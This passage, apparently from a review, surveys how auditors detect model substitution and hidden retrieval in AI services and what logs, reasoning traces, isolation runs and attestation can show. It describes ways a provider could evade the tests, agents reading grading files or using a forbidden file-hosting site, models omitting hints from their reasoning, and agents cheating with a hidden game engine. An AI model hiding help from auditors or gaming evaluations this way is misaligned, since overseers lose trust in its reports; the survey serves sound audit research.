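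Most of these methods fail when retrieval is rare. Suppose a service consults its documents for 2% of questions. RAG-ID's majority vote over ten questions would almost never detect this, because most of the ten answers would come from the model alone. Even a tester who could recognise every lookup would have only a 64% chance of seeing at least one in 50 questions.

If 300 questions produce no sign of a lookup, and the test detects every lookup, the tester can be about 95% confident that the service looks things up for less than 1% of similar questions. This limit may not hold for other kinds of questions. For example, a service might retrieve documents only for questions about German tax law, and a tester who asked none would never trigger a lookup. Sampling randomly from real customers' questions would help, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

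A planted fact also can't reveal help that leaves the service's answer unchanged. A retrieved encyclopedia article may only repeat what the model learned in training, and a calculator returns the same sum that an accurate model would have computed without it.

A second model that checks the first one's answers may have no documents, so an outsider has nowhere to plant a number. If the checker approves 95% of the answers unchanged, their text is exactly what the first model would have produced alone. Only the other 5% could reveal the checker, and the outsider doesn't know which answers those are.

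## Can tests from outside reveal that another model answers?

Hidden retrieval is much easier to detect when the tester knows which model a service runs, but the name on the service may be wrong. Some resellers have answered requests for GPT-5 with what looks like a small open model. Asking the service which model it runs doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three open models a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, an assistant from Meta, and the models then revealed their real identity much less often.

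Researchers therefore use a statistical comparison. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the named model, then checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

### One distribution or two

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The tester therefore compares distributions, meaning the probabilities of all possible answers, rather than single answers. A good test rarely indicates a difference when the two distributions are the same, and often detects one when they differ. The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power.

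Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its name and a simple test. The tester sends the same prompts to both sources, several times each, and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. The test then calculates:

gap = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

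If both groups come from the same model, the gap should be close to zero. If two answers from the same group match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different groups match at only 10, the gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To find out whether chance could produce a gap that large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two groups and recalculate the gap.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect alterations such as watermarking and quantisation (storing a model's parameters less precisely to save money). It detected a complete change of model every time, except between some versions of Meta's Llama, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

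Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model from a particular provider, in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. A difference doesn't necessarily mean that another model was answering, because quantisation or a software error can also cause one. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

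### Ranking the service's answers

A tester who runs the trusted copy on their own computer can also see how likely it was to produce each word. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use this information as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the service once.
2. Give the same prompt to the trusted copy 100 times.
3. Score all 101 answers. At each token, the trusted copy sorts its whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the tester notes the position of the token that the answer actually used. The score is the average logarithm of these positions.
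4. Rank the service's answer among the other 100. If 83 of them have lower scores, its rank is 0.83. A random number breaks any ties.
5. Repeat this with 100 different prompts and check whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the named model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the other 100 and is equally likely to take any rank among them, so over many prompts the ranks should be uniform. A different model will tend to produce words to which the trusted copy assigns lower probability, or to produce the most likely words too often, and the ranks will cluster towards one end.

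The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test. The tester sorts the *n* ranks from lowest to highest, calls the *i*th one *rᵢ*, and calculates:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *rᵢ*)²

With 100 prompts, the test sorts the ranks, compares them with the evenly spaced values 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and adds up the squared gaps. For an honest service, this total exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time, so a typical gap of about 0.07 per rank is enough for the test to report a difference.

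Uniform ranks don't prove that the models are identical. Two models can differ in ways the score doesn't measure, and high ranks on some prompts can cancel out low ranks on others.

The test is hard for a provider to recognise because it sends each prompt only once. The character-matching test, by contrast, sends each prompt about ten times, and a provider that noticed the repetition could pass those requests to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A determined provider could keep a list of those prompts, so an auditor would be safer using new ones.

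To measure the test's power, Zhu and colleagues replaced a varying share of a service's answers, from none to all, with a substitute model's and averaged the detection rate over that range. Both tests in the table sent 100 requests to the service. Since they allow a 5% false alarm rate, a test that couldn't tell the models apart would still average about 5%.

| Substitute | Rank test, average detection rate | Character-matching test, average detection rate |
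|---|---|---|
| Same model with a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |
| Same model, quantised to 4 bits | 39–64% | 21–63% |
| Same model, quantised to 8 bits | 5–13% | 4–16% |

The detection rate rises gradually with the share of substituted answers. If it instead jumped from 5% to 100% at a single share, an average detection rate of 89% would put the jump at about 12% of answers, and averages of 39–64% would put it between about 38% and 64%. For two of the three models quantised to 8 bits, the rank test did no better than chance even when the substitute gave every answer.

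The rank test also detected models that had received a little extra training, and it did better than the character-matching test when a completely different model gave the answers. It was less sensitive to formatting, too. The character-matching test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. The rate fell to 21% once the researchers restored the space. The rank test had flagged the model 19% of the time.

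### Mistakes that repeat

The rank test needs the model's parameters, so it doesn't work for closed models such as Claude or GPT-5. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text answers from the named model's official service. The test, called "knowledge boundary fingerprinting", uses facts so obscure that the model only just knows them, or gets them wrong in the same way every time.

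One question is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 consistently gives as 126°C. The tester only needs to see whether the service under test gives the same answer, correct or not. Common facts are less useful because nearly every model gets them right, and so are extremely obscure ones, because the model's answer changes each time.

Fang and colleagues compared the three kinds of question on four models. A model repeated its own answers to the boundary questions 84–93% of the time, and other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time. For common facts, other models agreed 78–96% of the time. For the most obscure facts, even the same model repeated its answers less than half the time.

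The test has three stages:

1. **Choosing questions.** The official model proposes obscure numerical facts, and the tester asks it about each one several times. The tester keeps those with stable answers and usually drops any that a small, cheap model answers the same way.
2. **Measuring ordinary variation.** The tester asks the official model all the remaining questions again and counts how many answers have changed. The test uses a cautious upper estimate of this rate.
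3. **Testing the service.** The tester puts the same questions to the service and checks whether it disagrees with the stored answers more often than ordinary variation can explain.

GPT-5.4 changed its answers to about five of 317 questions (1.6%). The cautious upper estimate of that rate is about 4.1%, so at the 5% significance level, the test would reject a service whose answers differed on at least 20 questions (6.3%). A weak substitute would differ on far more. GPT-4.1-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, disagreed with the flagship models' stored answers 72–79% of the time.

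In tests of 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper than the named one or in the same price range. It wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine services, and none of 28 in a later round in September 2026 that included 13 newer models. If these 44 results are independent, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The most expensive test, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

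KBF did worse when the substitute was more expensive than the named model, detecting 72 of 85 such cases. A stronger model often answers correctly the questions that a weaker one only just gets right, so the two models' answers match. A reseller has little reason to make this swap, but the result matters for undisclosed help, which normally improves a system's answers. KBF would be most likely to detect a secret search engine that corrected mistakes the model usually repeats.

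Fang and colleagues also tested real resellers. KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms, including six sold as Claude models. Chance alone should produce at most one or two flags in 28 tests at the 5% level. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, but others were far above it. One reseller's "Claude Opus 4.6" gave different answers to 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% for the genuine model.

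Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. The difference is hard to explain as random error in the test, but it doesn't identify the model behind the cheaper version. Fang and colleagues say that a flag should lead to further investigation and isn't proof of what the provider did.

### Do the newer tests answer the earlier criticism?

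In 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only test could reliably catch a determined provider swapping models. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models, but the classifiers distinguished full-precision models from their 8-bit copies with only 49–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Telling such close scores apart takes many repeated runs, which rate limits and costs usually rule out.

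They also tried the character-matching test, which detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Its detection rate started out higher for larger models but fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

Comparing token probabilities was more sensitive, but a model's probabilities changed with the hardware and software running it. Even in 100 queries with random choice switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy. Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities the strongest software evidence, but still not accurate enough. Many services don't report them in full, or at all.

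The newer tests address part of this. KBF can detect a completely different model with a few hundred questions, for less than a dollar. It allows for ordinary variation by measuring how often the genuine model's answers to the same question differ. The rank test takes token probabilities only from the tester's own copy of the model, so the provider doesn't have to report any. When the researchers ran the same model on a different graphics chip, the rank test flagged it only 6–9% of the time.

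Neither test reliably detects subtle changes. The rank test missed most 8-bit copies, and KBF flagged none of nine services running quantised models, some of them at only 4 bits. Whether this is a failure depends on what the auditor wants to know. A customer who has paid for full precision would want a test that detects quantisation, but Fang and colleagues designed KBF to ignore subtle changes, because an honest reseller may use different hardware or add its own instructions. In their trials with added instructions and changed temperatures, KBF rejected none of 30 genuine services, while the character-matching test rejected 29. Those services did produce a different distribution of answers, so the rejections were arguably correct by the character-matching test's own definition.

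Providers may also be able to evade the newer tests. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that knew how it worked. KBF's standard format puts ten obscure numerical questions in each request, which makes it fairly recognisable. Four formats that look more natural, including single questions in ordinary wording, worked just as well in smaller trials, but a provider could still send any question about an obscure boiling point to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues also cite an attack called GhostPrint, in which a provider trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers that identify an expensive one.

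### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also send some requests to the named model and the rest to a cheaper one. This resembles selective assistance in poker, except that the provider usually accepts slightly worse answers to save money.

If a share *ε* of requests goes to the substitute, the service's distribution of answers is (1 − *ε*) times the named model's plus *ε* times the substitute's. When the two models give similar answers, halving *ε* quadruples the number of queries the tester needs, the same rule as for solver use. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) show in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that the tester can do better if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the named model almost never would. They call such an answer a "tell".

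IRIS tests for signs of another model by requesting random numbers or coin flips, because language models are bad at producing random output and each is biased in its own way.

Suppose the substitute produces a tell in half of its answers. If it handles 10% of requests, 5% of all answers will contain a tell, and the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in about 60 queries. If it handles 5%, the tester needs about 120, so halving the share only doubles the number of queries. In poker, a single play can't reveal that an expert used a solver, because the expert could plausibly have made any one of the solver's recommended plays unaided.

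This works only if the named model almost never produces the same tell. For a false-alarm rate of 5% over 60 queries, an honest service can produce the tell in no more than about 1 in 1,200 answers. To be 95% confident of that, the tester would have to see about 3,600 answers from the trusted copy without a tell.

In an analysis of 17 commercial and open models, the typical pair needed roughly 64 queries when the substitute handled 5% of requests, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These figures measure how well the scores separate mixed services from honest ones, without a threshold fixed in advance. The version intended for real audits sets a threshold first, and halving the substitute's share then requires about four times as many queries rather than twice as many. With 80 queries and the substitute handling 30% of requests, this version detected 85% of cases and had a 1.7% false-alarm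 rate.

The 85% excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, in which the models were too similar or the named model had no distinctive habits. If IRIS missed all of those, its overall detection rate would be about 68%. IRIS is also sensitive to how a provider runs a model. In a live test, it found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers of the same open model. Fang and colleagues' adaptation of IRIS rejected four of 16 genuine services. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but both results suggest that an IRIS flag alone is weak evidence of a different model.

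KBF can also detect partial routing. With the four cheap substitutes tested, it caught 95% of mixed services when the substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the substitute. With four substitutes closer in quality to the named model, the share needed was 22% to 55%. Every question had to be asked twice to get these results. They come from simulations that mixed stored answers at random, not from live services dividing their traffic.

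The share of requests sent to a substitute model is harder to estimate when the substitute is unknown. Suppose the genuine model's answers differ from its stored answers 4% of the time, and the service's answers differ from them 20% of the time. A weak substitute whose answers differ 76% of the time would have to handle (20 − 4)/(76 − 4), or about 22%, of the requests. A better one whose answers differ 36% of the time would have to handle half of them. The 20% rate alone can't show which substitute is in use, so KBF reports a range based on a list of possible substitutes.

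All of these calculations assume that the provider picks at random which requests to send to another model. A provider can instead choose them deliberately, like a poker player who saves the solver for large pots. It might send only easy questions to the cheap model. KBF would then detect nothing, because its questions are all about obscure facts and the genuine model would answer them. The provider might also use the cheap model only at busy times, or only for established customers, so that a new account set up for an audit would never encounter it.

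### Who holds the trusted copy?

Each of these tests is only as reliable as the reference copy, which the tester assumes is genuine. For an open model, anyone with enough computing power can download the published parameters and run them. For a closed model, the tester has to use the developer's official service as the reference, so the tester can check a reseller but not the developer.

| Test | What it needs as a reference | Open model from any provider | Closed model from a reseller | Closed model from its own developer |
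|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character matching (Gao and colleagues) | Sample answers | Yes | Yes | Only changes over time |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The model's parameters | Yes | No | No |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Answers from the official service | Yes | Yes | Only changes over time |
| IRIS (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) | Sample answers from the named model and likely substitutes | Yes | Yes | Only changes over time |

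The official reference for a closed model may come through another company. Fang and colleagues collected their reference answers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and got those for Claude Opus 4.6 from Amazon's cloud service. If either company had altered the model, KBF could have flagged honest resellers and passed one that made the same alteration. Fang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave consistent answers through five different routes, which makes such an alteration less likely for that model.

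Some researchers have tried to reduce the role of chance in these comparisons. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the character-matching and rank tests both check whether answers fit a distribution, without using the random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices) behind a particular answer. Even with a shared seed, though, the tester would still have to run the genuine model as a reference to see what that seed should produce.

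When the only copy of a model belongs to the company under audit, the tester has no independent source of reference answers. If OpenAI's own service were secretly sending requests for one model to another, reference answers from that service would contain the same mixture, and the test would show no difference.

A tester can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Fang and colleagues did this with GLM-5, a Chinese model, and found that disagreement with its original answers rose from 4.2% in March 2026 to 16.5% in September. Something had evidently changed, but the test couldn't show whether it was the model, its settings or the software around it. Comparing different accounts, regions or times of day could also reveal that a company treats some requests differently.

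None of these comparisons can reveal an arrangement that has been in place for all users since launch. Fang and colleagues count any retrieval or tools in the official service as part of the reference. If a developer has always had a second model correct the first one's answers, those corrections are part of the fingerprint, and the service will match it. To find the second model, an auditor would need evidence from inside the company, such as routing logs or an attestation from trusted hardware.

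## What can an auditor with inside access establish?

An auditor inside the company can look for the undeclared component directly, while outsiders can only compare a developer's own service with itself. The auditor can examine logs of what the system contacted, read the model's written reasoning, repeat a test with the outside connections cut, or get a signed report from the hardware about the software it is running. Each of these checks can miss undisclosed help, but in different ways.

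### Logs of tool calls and network traffic

An agent's software usually keeps a log as the agent works. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the material for an audit includes the agent's instructions and available tools, each tool call and its result, and the final output.

The most useful log entry for finding hidden retrieval is the full text that the software sent to the model before each reply. If the software added three passages from a document store to a question, they will appear in that text even though the model made no tool call to retrieve them. TRACE, a test system described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves this text along with every tool call and every change to the agent's files. It also records which model the researcher requested and which model the provider reports having used. Different names would reveal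 a substitution, but a dishonest provider can report the name the researcher requested.

Even an accurate log can be incomplete. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's own log has one entry per action. If the action is to run a script, the log contains the command but not the files the script opened or the websites it contacted. AgentSpy therefore runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file.

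Bühler and colleagues used AgentSpy on 77 tasks, with three models attempting each task three times. In 7% of the cases where all three attempts passed the tests, the agent had read the files used for grading. In 18%, it had done things unrelated to the task. An auditor who saw only the test results would have missed both. An auditor who knows that the agent opened a grading file can examine that specific run, though opening the file doesn't prove that the agent used what was in it.

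In one case from a series that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. The finished spreadsheet might look the same whether or not they had used the site, but a recording of their network traffic would show the connection to it.

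A recording covers only the machines it runs on. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, the recording shows the connection to that company, but not whether a search engine, a second model or a person was involved there. An auditor of a deployed product therefore has to identify and record every machine that handles a customer's question.

### Protecting the log from changes

The company under audit usually keeps the log, so it could alter the log before handing it over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

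Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a system that makes such changes detectable (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). It uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. The company could hide an edit by recalculating all the later hashes, so the system also publishes a combined hash for each batch of entries on a public blockchain, which the company can't rewrite.

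The researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. The full system detected every change without a false alarm. Hash-linking alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The researchers estimate that publishing the hashes on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

These protections apply only to actions that reach the recorder. If a search bypasses it between entries 1,041 and 1,042, they still link and the log shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not one of their goals.

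A complete log also creates a privacy problem, since it may contain customers' questions and personal data. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each entry under a separate key but can leave the tool's name and the time readable. An auditor could count the searches in 1,000 entries, choose three that look odd and ask for only those three keys.

### Checking the log against a supplier's records

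The supplier of an outside tool, such as a search company, has its own record of the requests it received. An auditor can compare that record with the AI developer's logs, much as poker investigators use GTO Wizard's Fair Play Check to compare hands with lookups.

Suppose a company's log contains 1,200 searches for one day, but its search supplier billed it for 1,500. The company has to explain the other 300, which may be automatic retries or come from another product that shares the account. If the totals match, the auditor has learned something only about that account with that supplier.

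*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a more exact version called Sello. Each time an agent uses a tool, the supplier signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log. The receipt gives the time, the type of action, and hashes of the request and the result. If the owner cooperates, an auditor can hash a request in the company's log and check that it matches the receipt. The company can't forge a receipt without the supplier's signing key.

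The value of a signed receipt depends on who signs it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a different design, in which the software that runs the agent produces and signs the receipts. These can expose false statements in a model's output, such as that a tool returned five results when it returned three. They are much less useful against a dishonest company, because the company controls the signing software.

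Supplier receipts can prove a call took place, but not that the auditor has seen every receipt. If the public log holds 20 matching receipts and its operator returns only 10, those 10 will still pass every check. A supplier that doesn't take part produces no receipts, and Figuera, who developed Sello, puts its adoption in 2026 at "zero". If the company runs its own document store, there is no outside supplier, so nobody else has a record of its use.

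### Does the system mention the help it used?

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. An auditor who can read these steps might expect to find a mention of any outside text that influenced the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge using hints. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option, and checked the model's reasoning if it switched to that option when given the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

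Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In one kind of hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer. In another, the model had supposedly chosen it before. A third put an answer key in tags labelled as metadata, which is similar to a search agent finding a leaked benchmark answer.

The five kinds of written hint changed the models' answers 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table gives Young's results for eight of the 12 models. The last column comes from a cruder keyword search of the text a user would see.

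| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Final answer contained a keyword from the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 29.8% |

The higher rates don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. The rates also depended heavily on the judging method. A second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate for Qwen3.5-27B of 98.9%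 instead of 68.3%.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rate was 79.4% for hints about unauthorised access to the answers, 69.9% for the metadata answer key, and only 35.5% for the models' own supposed earlier answer.

Chance may explain part of that last figure. Young ran each question only once with each hint, and a model can change its answer by chance. The sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches to the chosen option, so chance probably accounts for no more than about that many. Removing 186 cases from the 650 in which an earlier answer seemed to influence the model would raise the rate at which models mentioned the hint from 35.5% to about 50%.

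An auditor who sees only final answers will miss most of these acknowledgements. Keywords from the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. A related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that 11.8% of hint-influenced cases had no acknowledgement in either the reasoning or the final answer.

A mention of outside text is therefore a useful lead, but the lack of one is weak evidence that no such text was used. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that outside text shaped an answer. If the model mentions such text 70% of the time when it shapes an answer, the lack of a mention lowers the probability to 23%. If the rate is 25%, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only to 43%.

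A model's reasoning also won't show help that the company's software arranges outside that model, such as sending a question to a different model or having a second model rewrite the answer. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, as Bühler and colleagues note, so the auditor may need the provider's cooperation to read it.

### Running the system with its connections cut

An auditor can also measure what outside help contributes by having the company run the same questions twice, once normally and once with every outside connection blocked. Kale's tests with search switched on and off were a less strict version of this, because they relied on the model companies' own switches.

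Suppose the system correctly answers 410 of 500 questions when connected and 380 when isolated. The auditor then sorts the questions by how each one came out:

| | Right when isolated | Wrong when isolated |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when connected** | 365 | 45 |
| **Wrong when connected** | 15 | 75 |

The 365 questions that the system got right both times and the 75 that it got wrong both times reveal nothing about the connection. The evidence is in the other 60. If the connection made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin flip. The difference between the two counts would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. The z-score is:

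*z* = (45 − 15) / √60 ≈ 3.9

A gap this large in favour of the connected run would occur by chance about once in 19,000 tests. Pairing the questions makes the test much more sensitive. Treating 82% and 76% as results from two separate sets of 500 questions would give a z-score of only about 2.3.

The connection raised the score by six percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about three points. It may have changed more answers than the net gain of 30. A search may have misled the system on some of the 15 questions it got right only when isolated, as sometimes happened in Kale's tests. Others may be due to random variation, which would also account for some of the 45 it got right only when connected.

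This result shows that the connection mattered, but not what the system consulted. It could have been a search engine, another model or a person. The system may also have had no outside help with the questions. Software that waits for a blocked service may time out and return half an answer, so the auditor should first check the isolated run for errors and cut-off replies.

The auditor can then restore one connection at a time. If the score recovers when the system can reach a particular address, the auditor can investigate that address, and the network records should show when the system contacted it. Questions that need no outside information, such as questions about a passage in the prompt, are a useful control. If isolation lowers the score on those too, a technical fault becomes more likely.

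Rare help can still go unnoticed. Suppose 30 answers differ between the runs for ordinary reasons, 15 in each direction, and outside help corrects five more. The counts are then 20 and 15, which gives a z-score of only about 0.8.

Isolation also has no effect on help that is already inside the sealed system. A document store, a second model or a file of saved answers on the same servers keeps working when the company unplugs the network. The two runs would then give similar scores, and an auditor could easily conclude that the model had worked alone. To find such help, the auditor needs an inventory of the files and programs inside the system.

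The boundary can also be hard to draw. A large commercial model may run across many machines that have to communicate, so the company can't disconnect every cable. The auditor has to decide which machines count as inside, and a company that wanted to keep a helper could describe the helper's machine as part of the model.

### What trusted hardware can attest

Attestation gives the auditor evidence about which program is running without relying on the company's description. Cai and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to software-only tests. It requires a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps the machine's owner from secretly altering the program inside. A typical check works like this:

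1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program as it loads. This hash is called a measurement. It should cover the file of model parameters too, because the same program can run many models.
2. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the random number in a report and signs it with a key protected inside the chip.
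4. The auditor uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the measurement with the hash of the declared program and model.
5. The report also includes an encryption key that belongs to the measured program. The auditor uses it to connect, which ensures that the answers come from that program and not from another machine.

Inside access can settle some questions that outside tests can't. For example, the rank test missed most models stored at 8-bit precision. But an 8-bit file has a different hash from the original, so a measurement that includes the parameters would reveal the change.

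The auditor still has to know what the measured program does. A matching hash shows that the program is the one the company declared, but the program could contain an undisclosed search function if nobody has read its code. A company that wants to keep its code secret could let the auditor inspect it in confidence and confirm that it produces the same hash.

Cai and colleagues report that the protection reduced the amount of work a system could handle by 2.88% to 15.38% and increased the wait for the first token by 9.23% to 16.18%. A half-second wait, for example, would become 0.55 to 0.58 seconds. Many services could accept that slowdown. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model, require much more computation for large models. Both methods require the provider to agree to take part.

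A larger gap is that the declared program may receive text prepared by an undeclared one. Suppose the measured program takes in a question, runs the named model and returns its answer, while another program in front of it searches the web and adds two paragraphs to each question. The hardware correctly reports that the declared model is running, and the model did produce the answer, but the report doesn't cover the added text. It wouldn't cover a hint typed in by a person either.

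The customer's device could prevent this by encrypting the question so that only the measured program can read it. No program in between could then add anything useful. But in many products, other software has to read the question first, for instance to add earlier messages or choose a model. The company would have to move all that software into the protected environment and let the auditor inspect it.

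Alternatively, the measured program could sign hashes of the exact text it received and the exact answer it produced. The auditor would send test questions and compare the hashes with the question sent and the answer received at the customer's end. The first hash would not match if a paragraph had been added to the question, and the second would not match if another model had rewritten the answer. The company's standard hidden instructions would also change the first hash, so the company would have to show them to the auditor.

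Attestation could also make logs more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that relays all tool calls inside a trusted execution environment, so that an auditor can check that nobody has disabled logging. They leave this for future work, and warn that a stolen signing key or a way to call tools outside the protected program would still defeat it.

### What auditors can demand

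An auditor needs a legal right or the company's agreement to use any of these methods. The EU AI Act gives the strongest rights to public authorities. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the EU's AI Office and national regulators. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

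Developers must also give information to companies that build products on their models, including, where applicable, how a model interacts with outside software. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must describe how the software components feed into one another, where applicable. That description should include any retrieval system or second model, but a regulator who reads only the documents can't tell whether the developer has left something out.

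The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Act gives no such power to an auditor hired by a customer or a newspaper.

The Act separately requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require the kind of cryptographic protection they built. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it. The duties for general-purpose models are therefore a surer basis for a request at the end of 2026.

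The most recent US commitments are voluntary. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

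That aim overlaps with the search for undisclosed help, since a model that reaches an unexpected system may be getting answers from it. But the auditors' stated task is to monitor safety, and a hidden document store that improves a product's accuracy might be safe and still make the company's description of the product false.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't specify which records the auditors will see. If an auditor wants to read the full text sent to the model, get network recordings from every machine or run a test with the connections cut, they will have to negotiate that access with the company paying for the audit.

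## How far does the poker comparison carry over to AI audits?

A poker site can't negotiate access to a player's second computer, but an auditor can sometimes look inside an AI system. Differences like this determine which lessons from poker are useful for AI audits. No published study appears to compare the detection of solver users with audits of deployed AI systems, so the comparison has to be inferred from separate evidence on each.

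*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work, and it tests whether AI agents cheat at games. The researchers asked agents to win chess or Go games from favourable positions and left a clue in the files that led to a hidden game engine. Calling the engine counted as cheating. GPT-6 Sol cheated in 82% of the games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2%. The researchers could see these calls because they ran the games, whereas a poker site can't see a solver running on a phone. But they warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

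| Condition | Poker site | AI auditor | Who is better placed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the helper | Not on a separate device | Not from outside, but often from inside | AI auditor, with access |
| Detecting occasional help | Needs a huge sample | Usually needs a large sample | Neither, in general |
| Choosing the questions | Takes the hands that are dealt | Can write new ones | AI auditor |
| Repeating a question | Exact situations rarely recur | Can ask it many times | AI auditor |
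| Removing the helper | Only in a supervised room | Sometimes, if the company cooperates | AI auditor, with access |
| Scoring an answer | A solver can price each action | Many questions have no agreed answer | Poker site |
| Knowing the unaided level | Can compare many human players | May have no comparable system | Poker site |
| Testing normal behaviour | Scores the real games | Often sends test questions | Poker site |

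### What carries over

In both poker and AI audits, an outside observer cannot detect a helper that changes neither the answers nor their timing. Occasional help is also hard to detect. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated chess players who used an engine only after the hardest positions. Their test checks whether strong moves tend to follow difficult positions, a pattern that an overall agreement rate misses. Over 40 games with 40 scored moves each, it detected almost nobody who took help on five or fewer moves a game, 79% of those who took help on 12, and everyone who took help on 20.

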